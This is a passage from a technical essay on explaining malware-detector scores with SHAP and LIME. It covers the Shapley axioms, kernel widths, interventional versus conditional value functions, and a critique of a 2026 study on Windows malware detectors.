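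SHAP and LIME can even give the same feature opposite signs. Suppose an indicator raises the score by 0.6 in files without high entropy and lowers it by 0.4 in files with high entropy. For a file with both the indicator and high entropy, the indicator's Shapley value is 0.1, but the idealised LIME with $s=1$ gives it −0.13. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a precursor to their SHAP paper, observed reversals of this kind when they compared the Shapley kernel with LIME's software on a decision tree that used ten features. They rightly concluded that the choice of kernel matters, but we can't tell from a reversal alone which sign to believe.

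### LIME's record on each axiom

The idealised LIME satisfies four of the five properties that defenders of SHAP usually cite. Additivity holds because LIME's coefficients are linear in the scores. The dummy property holds because a dummy feature adds nothing to any coalition, so its coefficient, an average of marginal contributions, is zero. Symmetry holds because two interchangeable features have the same keep probability and therefore get the same coefficient. Marichal and Mathonet prove these three results, and also that symmetry fails if the keep probabilities differ. Consistency holds because an average with fixed positive weights can't fall unless one of the marginal contributions falls.

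LIME fails the remaining axiom, efficiency. At $s=1$ its coefficients add up to 0.523, not 0.8. LIME's fitted model also has an intercept, 0.321 in this case, but adding it gives 0.843, which still doesn't match the file's actual score.

Lundberg and Lee's criticism of methods not based on Shapley values is therefore only half right for the idealised LIME, which lacks local accuracy but is consistent. This matters because consistency, in Young's version, was the most persuasive reason to use the Shapley value for explanations. More generally, Gevaert and Saeys explain that many rules average marginal contributions with weights that depend only on coalition size, and that of these only the Shapley value is efficient. An analyst who prefers SHAP to the idealised LIME on axiomatic grounds is therefore relying on efficiency.

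We could try to repair LIME by forcing its coefficients to add up. The table shows two ways to do so at $s=1$.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.800 | nothing |
| Idealised LIME | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.200 | 0.523 | efficiency |
| LIME, rescaled | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.306 | 0.800 | additivity, consistency |
| LIME, shortfall shared equally | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.292 | 0.800 | dummy, consistency |

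Both repairs keep C in first place. Rescaling breaks additivity, as it did for the Banzhaf value. The rescaled rule gives exactly SHAP's answer when applied separately to the part of the detector that handles A and B and the part that handles C, but it puts C first when applied to the whole detector. Sharing the shortfall equally preserves additivity, but it would give C 0.092 even in a detector that used only A and B.

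The uniqueness theorem implies that any such repair violates at least one of the axioms, but the violation may not matter to someone looking at one alert. An analyst who never splits the detector into parts will never see the rescaled rule give inconsistent attributions, and may reasonably care more about how the detector behaves on inputs close to the file.

Some other kernels satisfy fewer of the axioms than LIME's. *Faith-Shap* (2022), which extends Shapley values to groups of features, gives conditions for weighted regressions to satisfy each axiom. They always satisfy linearity. They satisfy symmetry exactly when the weights depend only on coalition size, and they satisfy the dummy axiom if the weights are proportional to the probabilities of coalitions formed by including each feature independently. LIME's exponential kernel meets both conditions. The Shapley kernel does not meet the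 second, but it still satisfies the dummy axiom, which follows from the original Shapley value formula.

A flat kernel combined with an efficiency constraint is one of several kernels in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that each define an attribution method. On the stricter detector, it gives 0.18 each to A, B and C, 0.21 to E and 0.03 to D, which the detector ignores. If an analyst is looking for features the detector really uses, the axioms give a reason to reject this method but not the idealised LIME, which gives D zero.

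### What the LIME package does differently

The LIME software that analysts run differs from the idealised version in how it fills in absent features, how many copies it draws and how it fits the model. The default tabular version draws 5,000 copies and uses mild regularisation. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the values that its coefficients approach as the number of copies grows.

Their formula has the same structure as the idealised one. Each coefficient is the weighted average score of copies that stay in the file's bin for that feature, minus the weighted average score of copies that leave it. What changes is the keep probability. With four equally likely bins, a copy has three ways to leave the original bin and only one way to stay, so

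$$q=\frac{1}{1+3e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}}$$

Suppose each indicator in the example corresponds to the file's own bin, so leaving the bin turns it off. At the default width for three features, $q$ is about 0.29. A and B then get about 0.42 each and C gets 0.2, so the package ranks the features in the same order as SHAP. These coefficients add up to 1.05, which is too much instead of too little. To put C first, the user would have to reduce $\nu$ from 1.5 to below about 0.53.

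The default gives the stricter detector's features much smaller coefficients. A raises the score only if a copy keeps both B and C, which has a probability of $q^2$, or about 0.076 with five features. LIME gives A, B and C 0.046 each and E 0.18, while SHAP gives A, B and C 0.2 each and E 0.18. This reversal occurs without unusual settings and is relevant to real malware detectors, because a path through a decision tree is a combination of conditions. If a path requires many conditions and each holds only in the file's own bin, LIME's random copies that meet one condition will rarely meet all the others, so the coefficient of every feature on the path will be close to zero.

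More features make the default version less local. With the 2,568 features of the newer EMBER format and four usable bins for each, $q$ is almost exactly a quarter. A typical copy keeps about 642 features in their original bins and changes the other 1,926, yet still gets a weight of 0.61. Features that are nearly always zero may have fewer bins, so the actual numbers will differ. Such a regression doesn't measure the effect of small changes to the file.

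The obvious remedy is a narrower kernel, but as $\nu$ shrinks, almost every random copy gets a negligible weight, and the regularisation pulls the coefficients towards zero. In an experiment on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg also found coefficients that changed sign as the width changed, so they recommend large widths. Large widths make LIME more stable but reduce the local fidelity that was the main reason to use it.

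LIME's attributions can depend on the number of bins even when the classifier is linear. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, the file has a value of 1.5, and the classifier multiplies the feature by a coefficient $\lambda$. Interventional SHAP gives the feature $1.5\lambda$. LIME compares the middle of the file's bin with the middles of the other bins, so with four bins it gives about $3.3\lambda$. With five bins, the file falls into the central one, the differences cancel, and the feature gets zero however large $\lambda$ is. This does not violate the dummy axiom, which applies only to features that the classifier ignores. (SHAP would also give zero to a value exactly equal to the average.) Still, an auditor wouldn't want a feature's attribution to drop to zero because someone changed the number of bins.

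*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis by the same pair, found that the kernel width could also reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. For a model that computes $10x_1-10x_2$, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 when $\nu$ was 1, but the second coefficient was zero when $\nu$ was 0.53. The analysis used a variant of LIME that measures distance between the raw inputs. In the default version, which measures distance only by counting changed bins, the coefficients for a linear model don't depend on the width.

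The later paper identified a different artefact that does affect the default version. If a classifier gives high scores only in one small region, a file far from that region can still get a large coefficient for a feature just because the file's value for that feature falls in the same bin as the region. The paper demonstrated this with a two-feature tree whose output was constant around the file being explained.

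Sampling and regularisation have less effect on the axioms. With few features, 5,000 copies are enough to approach the theoretical values, and Garreau and von Luxburg found almost no difference between the default regularisation and none. With 2,568 features there are fewer than two copies per coefficient, so the individual coefficients will be very noisy. Some versions of LIME also select a subset of features. The implementation in *SPEX* (2025), for instance, uses the lasso, a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The selection can depend on the whole classifier, so additivity no longer holds in general. A strict cap on the number of features can also break symmetry. If LIME can keep only two features and ranks C first, it has to drop either A or B, even though they are interchangeable.

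LIME still doesn't satisfy efficiency. All files in the same set of bins get the same LIME coefficients apart from sampling noise, even if the classifier scores them differently, so a single fitted model can't match all their scores. But when a LIME explanation looks wrong in practice, the cause may be the bins or the noise rather than the lack of efficiency. Switching to SHAP would then help for reasons unrelated to the uniqueness theorem.

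### No free lunch

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe LIME, KernelSHAP and six other methods as approximations of a classifier within some neighbourhood, meaning a distribution of perturbed inputs. They prove that no explanation is best in every neighbourhood. When two methods fit the same kind of model with different weights, which one fits better can therefore depend on the neighbourhood.

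Their theorem uses the simple model whose largest error over all inputs is as small as possible. Let $\delta$ be that error. They prove that however accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $\delta$. By the definition of $\delta$, every simple model has an error at least that large at some input, so any neighbourhood containing that input is enough.

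The table compares the fitted models on the original example detector, with $s=1$ for LIME.

| Indicators left | Detector's score | SHAP's model | LIME's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.843 |
| B, C (or A, C) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.682 |
| A, B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.643 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.521 |
| A (or B) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.482 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.321 |

SHAP's model is exact for four of the eight coalitions, and LIME's is closer for the other four. LIME better predicts what happens if an attacker removes only A, while SHAP better predicts what happens if the attacker removes both A and B. No linear model is exact for all eight coalitions, because the effect of A depends on B. The smallest worst-case error a linear model can achieve is 0.15, and the model that achieves it has SHAP's three coefficients but an intercept of 0.15 instead of 0. This gives some support to SHAP's order,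 but only for someone who cares equally about all eight coalitions.

On the six intermediate coalitions, which all have the same Shapley weight, LIME's model has less than half the total squared error of SHAP's. SHAP's model fits these coalitions less closely because, to satisfy efficiency, it has to match the scores of the empty and full coalitions.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) prove a related limit in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*. A method that always produces simple explanations can't both match the classifier exactly on every input and use the same explanation throughout. They call the second requirement consistency, but it is unrelated to Lundberg and Lee's consistency. SHAP meets the first requirement by changing its explanation between inputs. For example, B gets 0.3 for the original file and 0.6 once A is removed. An analyst who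 uses the 0.3 to predict B's value after an edit will be misled.

Deletion tests also favour different methods depending on how many features are deleted. If we break the tie in favour of A, SHAP ranks the features A, B, C and LIME at $s=1$ ranks them C, A, B, the same two rankings as in the earlier illustration. LIME therefore wins after one deletion and SHAP after two. No ranking could win both times, because the best single feature to delete is C, but the best pair is A and B, which excludes C.

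Han and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments. They explained predictions of a neural network trained on World Health Organization life-expectancy data, then perturbed the features that each method ranked as least important. LIME and KernelSHAP did well when the test replaced features with zero, a perturbation similar to the ones they use. Methods based on the model's gradient, or local slope, did well when the test added small random noise. The experiments didn't distinguish LIME from KernelSHAP, whose explanations were similar on these data.

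Because fit depends on the neighbourhood, Han and colleagues propose a different test, model recovery. If the classifier is the same kind of simple model that the explanation uses, the explanation should reproduce it. LIME and KernelSHAP both pass this test for yes/no features. In the example detector, C has a purely additive effect of 0.2, and both methods recover it.

For continuous features, both SHAP and LIME fail the test, at least in the versions that Han and colleagues analyse, which set features to zero and don't use bins. If a detector's score is a tenth of the file's entropy and the entropy is 7, both methods give 0.7 instead of the coefficient, 0.1. A defender of SHAP could reply that entropy did contribute 0.7 to this file's score, and that using the test means assuming an explanation should report slopes. Either way, the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other,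 since both fail it. For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend gradient methods and a variant of LIME that adds random noise. Gradient methods are of little use for the tree ensembles common in malware detection, because a tree's score is flat between its thresholds and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

Lundberg and Lee argued that the axioms justify one particular kernel, where LIME had used a heuristic. They never argued that Shapley values give the best fit in every neighbourhood, so these results do not refute the case for SHAP. The no-free-lunch theorem also doesn't imply that all explanations are equally good, because the neighbourhood in which an explanation fails may contain only files that no attacker could produce.

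But the theorem does show that we can't infer from SHAP satisfying the axioms that it describes the detector more accurately around this file. Of the properties compared here, only efficiency separates SHAP from the idealised LIME. The regression enforces efficiency by putting infinite weight on the original file and on a file with every feature removed. That makes sense for an analyst who wants to know how the score got from 0 to 0.8. If the analyst instead wants to know which single change would lower the score, it is hard to see why the empty file should count at all, and on the example detector LIME with a narrow kernel gives the right answer, C.

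## Mathematical results on the choice of value function

The comparison of SHAP with the idealised LIME used the same value function for both methods, and Shapley's theorem also assumes that a value function is given. In practice, the treatment of absent features must be set by an analyst or a software default before the axioms can apply.

Researchers don't agree on which value function is standard. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), the interventional value function is the most common. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the conditional one has become standard. Both papers trace their choice to Lundberg and Lee, whose work gives some support to each. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, found it hard to compute, and approximated it with the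 interventional one by assuming that the features are independent.

### Three games from one detector

Let $x_S$ be the file's own values for the features in coalition $S$, and let $\bar S$ be the absent features. The reference file is $x'$, and $X$ is a random file from the background data. The three value functions are then

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S}),\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

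The single-baseline version inserts fixed reference values. The interventional version combines the explained file with each background file and averages the scores of the resulting hybrids, some of which may contain values that never occur together. The conditional version avoids this by averaging only over background files that match the explained file on the features in $S$.

Suppose a detector's score is $0.6A+0.4C$, where A is high entropy and C is a suspicious import. The detector ignores B, an odd section name. In the background data, A and B always occur together, A and C are independent, and each indicator is present in half the files. We want to explain why a file with all three indicators scores 1, using a file with none of them as the reference.

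| Coalition | Single baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A, B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The interventional and conditional games differ only in the two rows with B but without A. An odd section name implies high entropy, so the conditional game gives B alone a value of 0.8. The interventional game sets B to present but keeps A's value from the background file. The detector ignores B, so the average stays at 0.5.

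The Shapley values divide the difference between the last row and the first:

| Value function | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Interventional | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Interventional SHAP ranks A first and conditional SHAP ranks C first, yet both satisfy every axiom. In the interventional game, B is a dummy and must get zero. In the conditional game, A and B make the same difference to every coalition, so symmetry requires equal shares. Because this detector's score is a simple sum, the idealised LIME would return exactly the interventional SHAP values at any kernel width, and so would also rank A first.

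The reference file can also change the ranking. If the reference is a packed but harmless program that has A and B but not C, the single-baseline version gives A zero and C 0.4. These values account for the difference in score between the file being explained and that program, and entropy contributes nothing to that difference.

### Axioms about the game and axioms about the detector

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reviewed the ways researchers had applied the Shapley value to models and concluded that the differences between them make the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is too strong, since the theorem still holds for each game, but the theorem doesn't single out one explanation of a detector.

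They trace the problem to a confusion between two functions, the model $f$ and the game $v$. The Shapley axioms are about $v$, but people naturally read them as being about $f$. In the conditional example above, B is a dummy in the model because changing its value never changes $f$, but it is not a dummy in the game.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal case with two binary features that are always equal and a model that returns the first. If both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/4. The dummy axiom holds for the game, because learning the second feature changes the expected output, even though the model ignores that feature. Janzing and colleagues reply that we care about the model rather than the game.

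Conversely, a feature that a detector relies on heavily can be a dummy in the single-baseline game because the file and the reference file happen to have the same value for it. *Null importance* (2026) states more generally that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the value function.

Symmetry raises a similar problem. Suppose a detector weights A and C equally, with score $0.5A+0.5C$, and A is present in 10% of background files and C in half. For a file with both, interventional SHAP gives A 0.45 and C 0.25. Sundararajan and Najmi count this kind of result as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues think it makes intuitive sense, because the value further from its average explains more of the output's difference from the average. They are right if the analyst wants to explain that difference, but the numbers would mislead an analyst who wants to know how strongly the detector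 reacts to each indicator.

Sundararajan and Najmi also describe a failure of linearity, but their example changes the set of players. They explain $y^2$ with $y$ as the only player, then $x$ with $x$ as the only player, and finally $y^2+x$ with both. The feature $y$ gets 22.5 for the first function, zero for the second and 13.25 for their sum, where linearity would require 22.5. If both features are players throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 for the first function and 2 for the second, which add up to 13.25. Conditional SHAP is therefore additive as long as the set of players stays the same.

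That condition is easy to overlook, but changing the list of players can change the remaining players' values and ranking. If we remove B from the conditional game in the main example, A's value returns to 0.3 and A ranks first again. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy of a player can do more than split that player's share between the two copies, because it can also change other players' values. Consider a detector that scores 1 only if A and C both occur. With A and C as the players, each gets 0.375. If B joins as a copy of A, then A and B get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together, and C rises to 0.417, although neither the detector nor C's role in it has changed. The axioms don't determine whether several entropy measurements should count as separate players, so a malware analyst would have to decide.

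### Versions within versions

An analyst who chooses the conditional value function must still decide how to estimate it, because nobody knows the true conditional distributions of thousands of file features. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the obvious estimate, averaging the detector's output over the training files that match exactly on the coalition's features, fails badly when values rarely repeat. If every value in a file is unique, each non-empty coalition matches only the file itself. The first feature added then accounts for the whole difference from the average, and since every feature is equally likely to be first, all features get the same attribution. On a file with 2,568 unique values, each would get 1/2,568 of the total, regardless of how the detector uses them.

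Real malware features include many zeros, which repeat, but byte frequencies and entropies are nearly continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the danger using a linear model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, yet the conditional method gave the other seven non-zero attributions, and a tiny amount of noise in the data would have made all ten attributions identical. Treating nearby values as matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on what counts as nearby.

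The interventional value function also has variants. Kumar and colleagues describe how KernelSHAP draws the absent features together from one background file, while another method draws each of them separately. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if features A and B both occur and 0 otherwise, and that half the background files contain both features and the other half contain neither. When both features are absent and must be drawn, the average score is 0.5 if they are drawn together and 0.25 if they are drawn separately, so the total that the Shapley values divide also differs.

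Most malware detectors of this kind are tree ensembles, and the SHAP package has a dedicated explainer for them. According to the package's documentation, users can choose between an interventional setting, which requires background data, and a path-dependent one, which can use counts stored in the trees instead. The default is "auto", so an analyst can get a ranking without choosing either setting.

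In the interventional setting, *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) proves that, for each path through a tree, features that do not help separate the file from the reference file are dummies, so the algorithm can ignore most coalitions.

The path-dependent setting is harder to interpret. When the tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the number of training files that took it. Suppose a tree outputs 1 only if A and C both occur. In training, 40% of files had both, 40% had neither, 10% had only A and 10% had only C.

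If the tree splits on A first, knowing A leads into the branch where 80% of files also have C, so A alone has value 0.8, as in the conditional game. Knowing only C sends half the weight down each of A's branches, so C alone has value 0.5, as in the interventional game. A therefore gets 0.45 and C gets 0.15. If the tree splits on C first, A gets 0.15 and C gets 0.45, although the two trees score every possible file identically. Interventional SHAP gives A and C 0.3 each in both trees.

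*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in two trained trees that computed the same function but had different top features for a substantial share of the data. It also shows that the path-dependent game approximates neither the interventional nor the conditional game, even with very large datasets. An analyst explaining a detector's behaviour has little reason to use the path-dependent game, because its feature ranking can depend on the order of a tree's splits even when that order has no effect on any score.

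### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional value function is the right definition, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish the real properties of an object from the numbers that enter the model. Packing may cause both high entropy and odd section names in real programs, but inside the detector the input numbers alone cause the score. To find out what the entropy number contributes, we should therefore set it directly, without changing the others.

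The statistician's notation for setting a value by hand is $do(X_S=x_S)$. Setting one number does nothing to the others, so the absent features keep their usual joint distribution and the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

which is $v_{\text{int}}(S)$. Merely observing high entropy is different, because it also makes odd section names and other signs of packing more likely. The conditional value function therefore mixes the effect of entropy with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it. Janzing and colleagues urge others not to "improve" SHAP by estimating conditional distributions more accurately.

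The argument doesn't require knowing how file properties influence one another, which makes it attractive for malware analysis. But it applies to interventions on the input row, and analysts may care about interventions on the program. For example, someone who repacks an executable can't change its entropy without also changing its byte frequencies.

For such cases, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) develops an alternative in which changing one feature also changes the features it causes. (Some researchers reserve the word "interventional" for this version.) In the main example, if packing causes both A and B, changing B doesn't affect A, so B still gets zero. If B somehow caused A, B would get 0.15, as in the conditional game. The analyst needs to know which of these is true but can't learn it from the data, because A and B always occur together there.

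A second objection is that the interventional value function relies on scores for rows unlike any in the training data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with features $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product. Replacing the product with a value from another row produces an arithmetically impossible combination. The model had no opportunity to learn a sensible output for it, but the output still affects the explanation.

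Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither value function is better in general. They recommend the interventional one for explaining a particular model and the conditional one for learning about the world through a model. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each method, and then replaced up to ten of the features with their average values, in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

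This result was certain in advance because the model was linear in the log odds of default. For such a model, the interventional attribution of a feature is exactly the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average, so no other ranking could have done better on the test. The result confirms that interventional SHAP measures the effect of setting features to their averages, but it can't show that applicants should be asking about that effect.

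For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to correlated genes the model had left out. But interventional SHAP also recovered more of them when they trained a different linear model that spreads weight among correlated features. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional estimates took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the value function.

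Crediting features that a model does not use can also occasionally help an auditor. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on health survey data, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. Such credit could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers removed, though Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

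*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) also rejects the idea of a generally best reference distribution, saying that "each is the right answer to a different question". The questions differ in the main example, where a detector that reads only A and one that reads only B give the same score to every real file. Conditional SHAP gives both detectors the same attributions, while interventional SHAP gives 0.3 to whichever feature the detector reads.

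An auditor who wants to know what the detector uses needs that distinction, particularly if an attacker could change the section name without changing the entropy. A malware researcher studying which properties accompany high scores may not need it. The auditor has a good case for interventional SHAP, but only if features the detector doesn't read must get zero. That requirement applies to the explanation of $f$, and Shapley's dummy axiom doesn't guarantee it.

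### The 2026 malware study

In September 2026 Mohseni and colleagues applied these arguments to detectors of malicious Windows programs. They conclude that SHAP explains a chosen game rather than malware behaviour, and support this with four lemmas, two of which generalise the examples above.

Interventional SHAP builds hybrid files by taking some groups of features, such as headers or imports, from one file and the rest from another. Lemma 1 shows that if the groups are statistically dependent, these hybrids have a different distribution from real files. This is because drawing the two parts separately gives the product of their distributions, which equals the joint distribution only if the parts are independent.

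Mohseni and colleagues describe the hybrids as combinations that no real executable would exhibit, but the lemma doesn't prove this, because a weak correlation satisfies its premise even if every combination occurs in practice. Hybrids also don't necessarily make the attributions wrong, since their effect depends on how the detector scores them. In the main example, interventional SHAP scores impossible rows with A but not B, which does no harm because the detector ignores B.

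Lemma 2 covers conditional SHAP with perfectly redundant features. Suppose $m$ features each reveal the same hidden factor, such as packing, and the detector reads only the first. Each feature then gets

$$\phi_j=\frac{\text{score}-\text{average score}}{m}$$

All $m$ features carry the same information, so only the first one added changes the expected score, and each is first in $1/m$ of the orders. In the main example, $m$ is 2 for A and B, so A's share fell from 0.3 to 0.15.

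Lemma 3 extends this to imperfect proxies. If the detector's output is $g(A)$ and it ignores a second feature D, conditional SHAP gives D

$$\phi_D=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(A)\mid D]-\mathbb{E}[g(A)]\bigr)$$

Suppose a classifier's score is $g(A)=0.6A$, where $A$ is 1 if a file has high entropy and 0 otherwise. Half of all files have high entropy, but 90% of files with a short import list ($D=1$) do. Under the conditional value function, a file with both features gets Shapley values of 0.18 for $A$ and 0.12 for $D$.

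Lemma 4 follows directly. In another dataset, only 30% of the files with short import lists might have high entropy, and D's attribution would then be −0.06 for the same detector and the same file. This change of sign is a serious fault if the goal is to explain the detector, but the sign should change if the goal is to use conditional SHAP to study the data, because a short import list is evidence against high entropy in the new dataset.

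In the empirical part, Mohseni and colleagues trained malware detectors on three collections of file features: EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS, which was built to study how malware changes over time. For each collection, they used LightGBM and XGBoost, two widely used programs for building tree ensembles, and repeated the training with five random seeds. All six detectors were good, with the probability that a malicious file scored higher than a benign one ranging from 0.953 (XGBoost on EMBER-2024) to 0.996 (both programs on BODMAS).

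They then measured how the feature groups relate to one another. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the byte histogram, byte entropy and strings were correlated with one another, and more weakly with sections and headers. This is good evidence that the premises of the lemmas hold at least approximately for real files, and that the interventional and conditional games differ.

For EMBER-2024 they used a different measure, interaction information, which was highest among data directories, headers, digital signatures and imports, at about 0.20 bits. They present this synergy as evidence for Lemma 1, but it measures the information two groups provide about the outcome together, beyond what they provide separately. For example, two independent coin flips have maximal synergy about whether they match, although neither flip provides any information about the other. Synergy therefore doesn't show that the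 groups are dependent, as Lemma 1 requires.

The last experiment added exact duplicates of features to EMBER-2018. For 20 pairs of originals and copies in LightGBM, the attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, close to the 50% that Lemma 2 predicts for $m=2$. The researchers also increased the number of duplicates from 0 to 100. The mean loss over these settings was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost. The XGBoost results were erratic. The median loss was only 28.9%, and some feature groups lost more than 80% of their attribution while others briefly gained some.

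The experiment probably does not test Lemma 2, even though the 49.5% appears to confirm it. The lemma is about a fixed model that never reads the copies. If the trees had stayed the same, none of them would contain a copy, and a tree explainer would give the copies zero attribution. This is obvious for the interventional setting, and Kumar and colleagues note that it also holds for the path-dependent one, since the trees contain no information about features outside the model. The originals would therefore have lost 0%.

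Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, yet they attribute XGBoost's erratic results to how it breaks ties between duplicates when it selects splits. XGBoost selects splits during training, so the trees were probably refitted with the duplicates in the data. The refitted trees would use both originals and copies, so crediting both is correct. If the trees use the two about equally often, interventional SHAP would also give the originals about half of their former attribution.

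Larger numbers of duplicates would be a better test, because the lemma's prediction is more distinctive there. With 100 copies of the same feature, the original should lose 99% of its attribution, but LightGBM's losses levelled off between 40% and 50%. Mohseni and colleagues explain that additional copies enter few or no splits, so the situation remains close to $m=2$. But under the conditional value function, which copies the trees use makes no difference, so their explanation fits a method that depends on the trees' splits rather than the method in the lemma.

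A direct test would keep the original trees unchanged, add the copies to the list of players and estimate the conditional expectations. For exact copies, this would add little because the proof already gives the answer. We don't know how much credit conditional SHAP moves between real features that are related but not identical, such as the byte histogram and the byte entropy. The correlations suggest that it could be a lot.

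The duplicate experiment shows that when developers retrain a detector with a redundant column, a feature's attribution can fall by half with no change in accuracy. An auditor comparing the two versions should therefore add up the attributions of redundant features before concluding that the detector relies less on entropy.

### Axioms for the value function itself

A defender of the axiomatic approach can reply that we should choose the value function by axioms too. Sundararajan and Najmi partly do this. They restate linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom for the model and add two conditions. The first is that changing a feature's units doesn't change the attributions. The second, demand monotonicity, is that if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising it never lowers that feature's attribution either. Apart from minor technical conditions, only the single-baseline version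 of SHAP satisfies all of these.

This is an improvement because the axioms now refer to the detector. But integrated gradients becomes the unique method if we replace demand monotonicity with proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values whenever the model depends only on their sum. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For the function $(x_1+x_2)^3$, the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the single-baseline Shapley values are 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. Tree ensembles have no useful slopes, so integrated gradients is not an alternative to the single-baseline method in most malware work. The theorem does not determine which reference file to use.

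Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, put axioms directly on the value function. They want it to respect both the model $f$ and the density $p$, which measures how common each input is. Their versions of linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom therefore apply to $f$ and $p$ together. They also require that the value of the empty coalition depend only on the baseline, and that $v(S)$ depend only on inputs that match the file on the features in $S$.

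The decisive addition is robustness, which is meant to protect explanations from changes to the model on rare inputs. If two models differ by no more than $\varepsilon$ after we multiply the difference by the density, their value functions may differ by no more than a constant times $\varepsilon$. Yeh and colleagues prove that neither the single-baseline nor the conditional value function satisfies this condition, and that only one value function satisfies all their axioms:

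$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

Joint baseline Shapley scores the same hybrids as the single-baseline game but multiplies each score by how common the hybrid is, so impossible combinations count as zero.

We can apply it to the main example with the blank reference file. Each of the four kinds of file that occur has a probability of a quarter, and any row in which A and B differ has a probability of zero. The value is 0.1 for C alone, 0.15 for A and B together, 0.25 for all three, and zero for every other coalition. The Shapley values are 0.092 for A, 0.092 for B and 0.067 for C. This ranking differs from the earlier ones, and a feature that the detector never reads ties for first place.

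That doesn't violate the new dummy axiom, which requires zero only if the feature affects neither the score nor the density. Efficiency also means something different now. The attributions add up to the file's score times its probability, minus the same product for the baseline, which gives 0.25 here. Two files with the same score can have very different totals because one is rarer. An analyst who wanted efficiency so that the attributions would account for the detector's score no longer gets that.

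Joint baseline Shapley performs well mainly when judged by its own measure, score times density. Yeh and colleagues ran a deletion test on images, in which a smaller area under the curve means a faster fall and so a better result. Measured by score times density, joint baseline Shapley was best, with 0.207 against 0.27 for the single-baseline method and 0.348 for a conditional one. Measured by the score alone, the single-baseline method was best, with 0.504 against 0.549 and 0.556 for the other two. Joint baseline Shapley also needs an estimate of the density, but training the model for this took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 for the conditional method.

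Axioms for the value function therefore do not settle the choice. In the main example, B's attribution is zero under the single-baseline theorem and equal to A's under the joint-baseline theorem. Both results are correct, and both require the analyst to supply a reference file. To prefer one of them, the analyst must already have decided whether an explanation should describe the detector alone or the detector together with its data.

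The robustness axiom reduces the influence of inputs that are rare in the data, which is sensible if a malware detector's scores for them are accidents of training. But attackers can deliberately produce kinds of files that were rare when the detector was trained, and an analyst who wants to know how the detector treats such files has good reason to reject the axiom.

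## Mathematical limits on what SHAP values reveal

Once an analyst has chosen a value function, the axioms determine how to divide the score. But the analyst usually wants to learn something about the detector from the attributions, such as whether slightly higher entropy would raise the file's score. The axioms don't guarantee that such inferences are correct.

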